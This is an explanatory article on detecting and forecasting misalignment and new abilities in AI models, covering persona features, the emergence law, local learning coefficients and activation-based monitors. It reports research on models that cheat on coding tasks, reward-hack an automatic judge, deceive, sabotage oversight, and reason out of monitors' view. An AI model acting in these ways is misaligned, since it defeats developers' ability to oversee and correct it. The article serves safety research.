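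*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o before and after such training, using a sparse autoencoder. One feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made an ordinary model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misbehaviour.

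The researchers then fine-tuned separate models on 6,000 examples each and varied the share of bad examples.

| Type of data | Share of bad data at which the feature was clearly more active | Share sufficient for mild misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 5% | 75% |
| Health advice | 5% | 25% |

At 5 per cent, the models still scored zero on the test of misalignment. The feature was therefore more sensitive than the test, but the experiment doesn't show that the feature changes before the behaviour does, because it compared separate finished models at each share and did not track both through a single training run. The usual scoring rules would count an alarm triggered by the feature at 5 per cent as false, because those models never became measurably misaligned.

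The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored zero on the same test. Other tests showed that this kind of training increased deception and sabotage of oversight, so the feature may have picked up misbehaviour that the first test did not cover.

Forecasting with persona features avoids some of the problems of forecasting a new ability. The researchers think that the model learns these features during its original training and that fine-tuning only strengthens them, so developers can identify them before fine-tuning begins. The features also seem to recur in different models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four open-weight models and found that misalignment training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm. Strengthening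 a single feature could make an aligned model give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time.

Finding the right feature still depends partly on knowing what misbehaviour to look for. In the GPT-4o study, the researchers ranked features only by how much more active they became on the fine-tuning data, and the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were among the top 100. The ranking didn't require a test of misalignment, but the researchers needed one to find out which of the 100 features affected behaviour. They acknowledge that their case was easy because the problem was known, the fine-tuning was short and the effect was large.

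To show that persona features give early warning, researchers would need closely spaced checkpoints from individual fine-tuning runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes such an experiment as future work. Researchers would track internal measures and behaviour throughout training, and compare them with similar runs on harmless data to see how often the internal measures rise without misalignment.

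### Forecasts without a known circuit

If researchers can't identify the mechanism in advance, they can try methods that don't require them to, such as the "emergence law" Snell and colleagues developed in 2024. It relies on fine-tuning, which allows less capable models to do a task. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers measure how far different amounts of fine-tuning data lower the capability a model needs, fit a curve to the results and use it to predict when the ability will appear in stronger models.

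Suppose that with 10,000 fine-tuning examples, an ability first appears in models trained with 1 unit of computation. With 1,000 examples it first appears at 2 units, and with 100 examples at 4. Each tenfold cut in examples doubles the computation needed, so with 10 examples the ability should appear at about 8 units.

Using only small models, Snell and colleagues could predict whether an ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much computation. This is a moderate step up in size, since doubling both a model's weights and its training text takes about four times the computation. The method predicts which models will have the ability, but not at which training step a model will acquire it.

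The emergence law needs only a set of examples and a test, which makes it a strong alternative to circuit-based measures. To justify the extra research, a circuit measure would have to predict further ahead or predict when an ability will appear during a training run. However, the law works only if small models can learn the task with fine-tuning, so to forecast a dangerous ability, a developer would have to deliberately teach it to small models.

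Another approach measures how complex a network's current solution is. The local learning coefficient, λ, describes how much room there is for the weights to vary without making the loss much worse. Take all the nearby settings of the weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, so does the volume they occupy, and λ is the exponent:

volume ≈ constant × ε^λ

With a single weight w and a loss of w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε. That range has length 2√ε, so λ is ½. With a loss of w⁴, the length is 2ε^¼, so λ is ¼. If ε falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first range shrinks from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2. A lower λ means the loss constrains the weights less tightly, which makes the solution simpler in this sense.

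If λ changes during training, the network may have moved to a different kind of solution. Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout transformer training and found that it changed at the same time as known events, such as the formation of particular structures. They matched the changes to those events after training. Barez and colleagues write that nobody has yet used λ to predict a transition before it happened.

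Researchers can also estimate the coefficient for one attention head at a time. Wang and colleagues did this in 2025 for a two-layer transformer and found that the curves of heads with similar functions clustered together. The analysis also revealed a previously undescribed circuit for common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. The prefix-matching score, which detects only induction heads, could not have revealed this circuit. Being able to find unknown mechanisms is an advantage over circuit-based measures, but the estimates take a lot of computation, and researchers have tried the single-head method only on toy models.

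Some forecasts use more ordinary training statistics. Barez and colleagues cite work by Abahana and colleagues (2026) on reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores from an automatic judge while the quality of its answers falls. The forecast uses the judge's uncertainty, how far the model has moved from its starting behaviour and how varied its answers are. In pairs of cases where only one led to reward hacking, the forecast ranked the two correctly 82 per cent of the time. This shows that simple signals can be useful, although it concerns a change in behaviour during fine-tuning rather than a new ability.

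### What developers monitor

Many safety checks on AI models rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than Anthropic's earlier models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than an earlier model's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that read a model's activations directly, and wants to catch misaligned behaviour during training as well as after release. The company already uses such tools in production, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

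In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Goodfire and three other organisations will independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. Two months earlier, Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data, described how Goodfire had used them to predict how a stage of fine-tuning would change a model's behaviour. Goodfire also traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested ways to fix it.

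This work mostly concerns how a model behaves, whereas a circuit-based forecast would concern what it is about to be able to do. To act on such a forecast, a developer would need a complete procedure. Barez and colleagues outline one:

1. Track a chosen quantity at each checkpoint.
2. Decide in advance what range is acceptable and how to respond if the quantity leaves it.
3. When that happens, intervene, for example by changing the training data or returning to an earlier checkpoint.
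4. Test whether the intervention worked and whether the ability comes back.

They found no published system that carries out all four steps at scale, although researchers have demonstrated individual steps. Developers may do more internally than they publish.

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues also caution that nearly all the evidence for early warnings is retrospective, including the studies of grammar, factual recall and the local learning coefficient. They conclude that these signals need tests on future events before anyone can rely on them. Howe's blind tests of induction are a rare example of such tests, but they cover only small models.

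Barez and colleagues point to one problem that researchers have framed as a forecast from the start. In 2023, Biderman and colleagues asked whether developers can use smaller models, or early checkpoints of the same run, to predict that a large model will memorise a particular piece of text. They argued that such a forecast should above all avoid misses. A miss leaves the developer with a fully trained model that leaks the text, while a false alarm wastes only a cheap trial run. The trade-off is different for an alarm in the middle of a large training run, because pausing the run or returning to an earlier checkpoint could be expensive.
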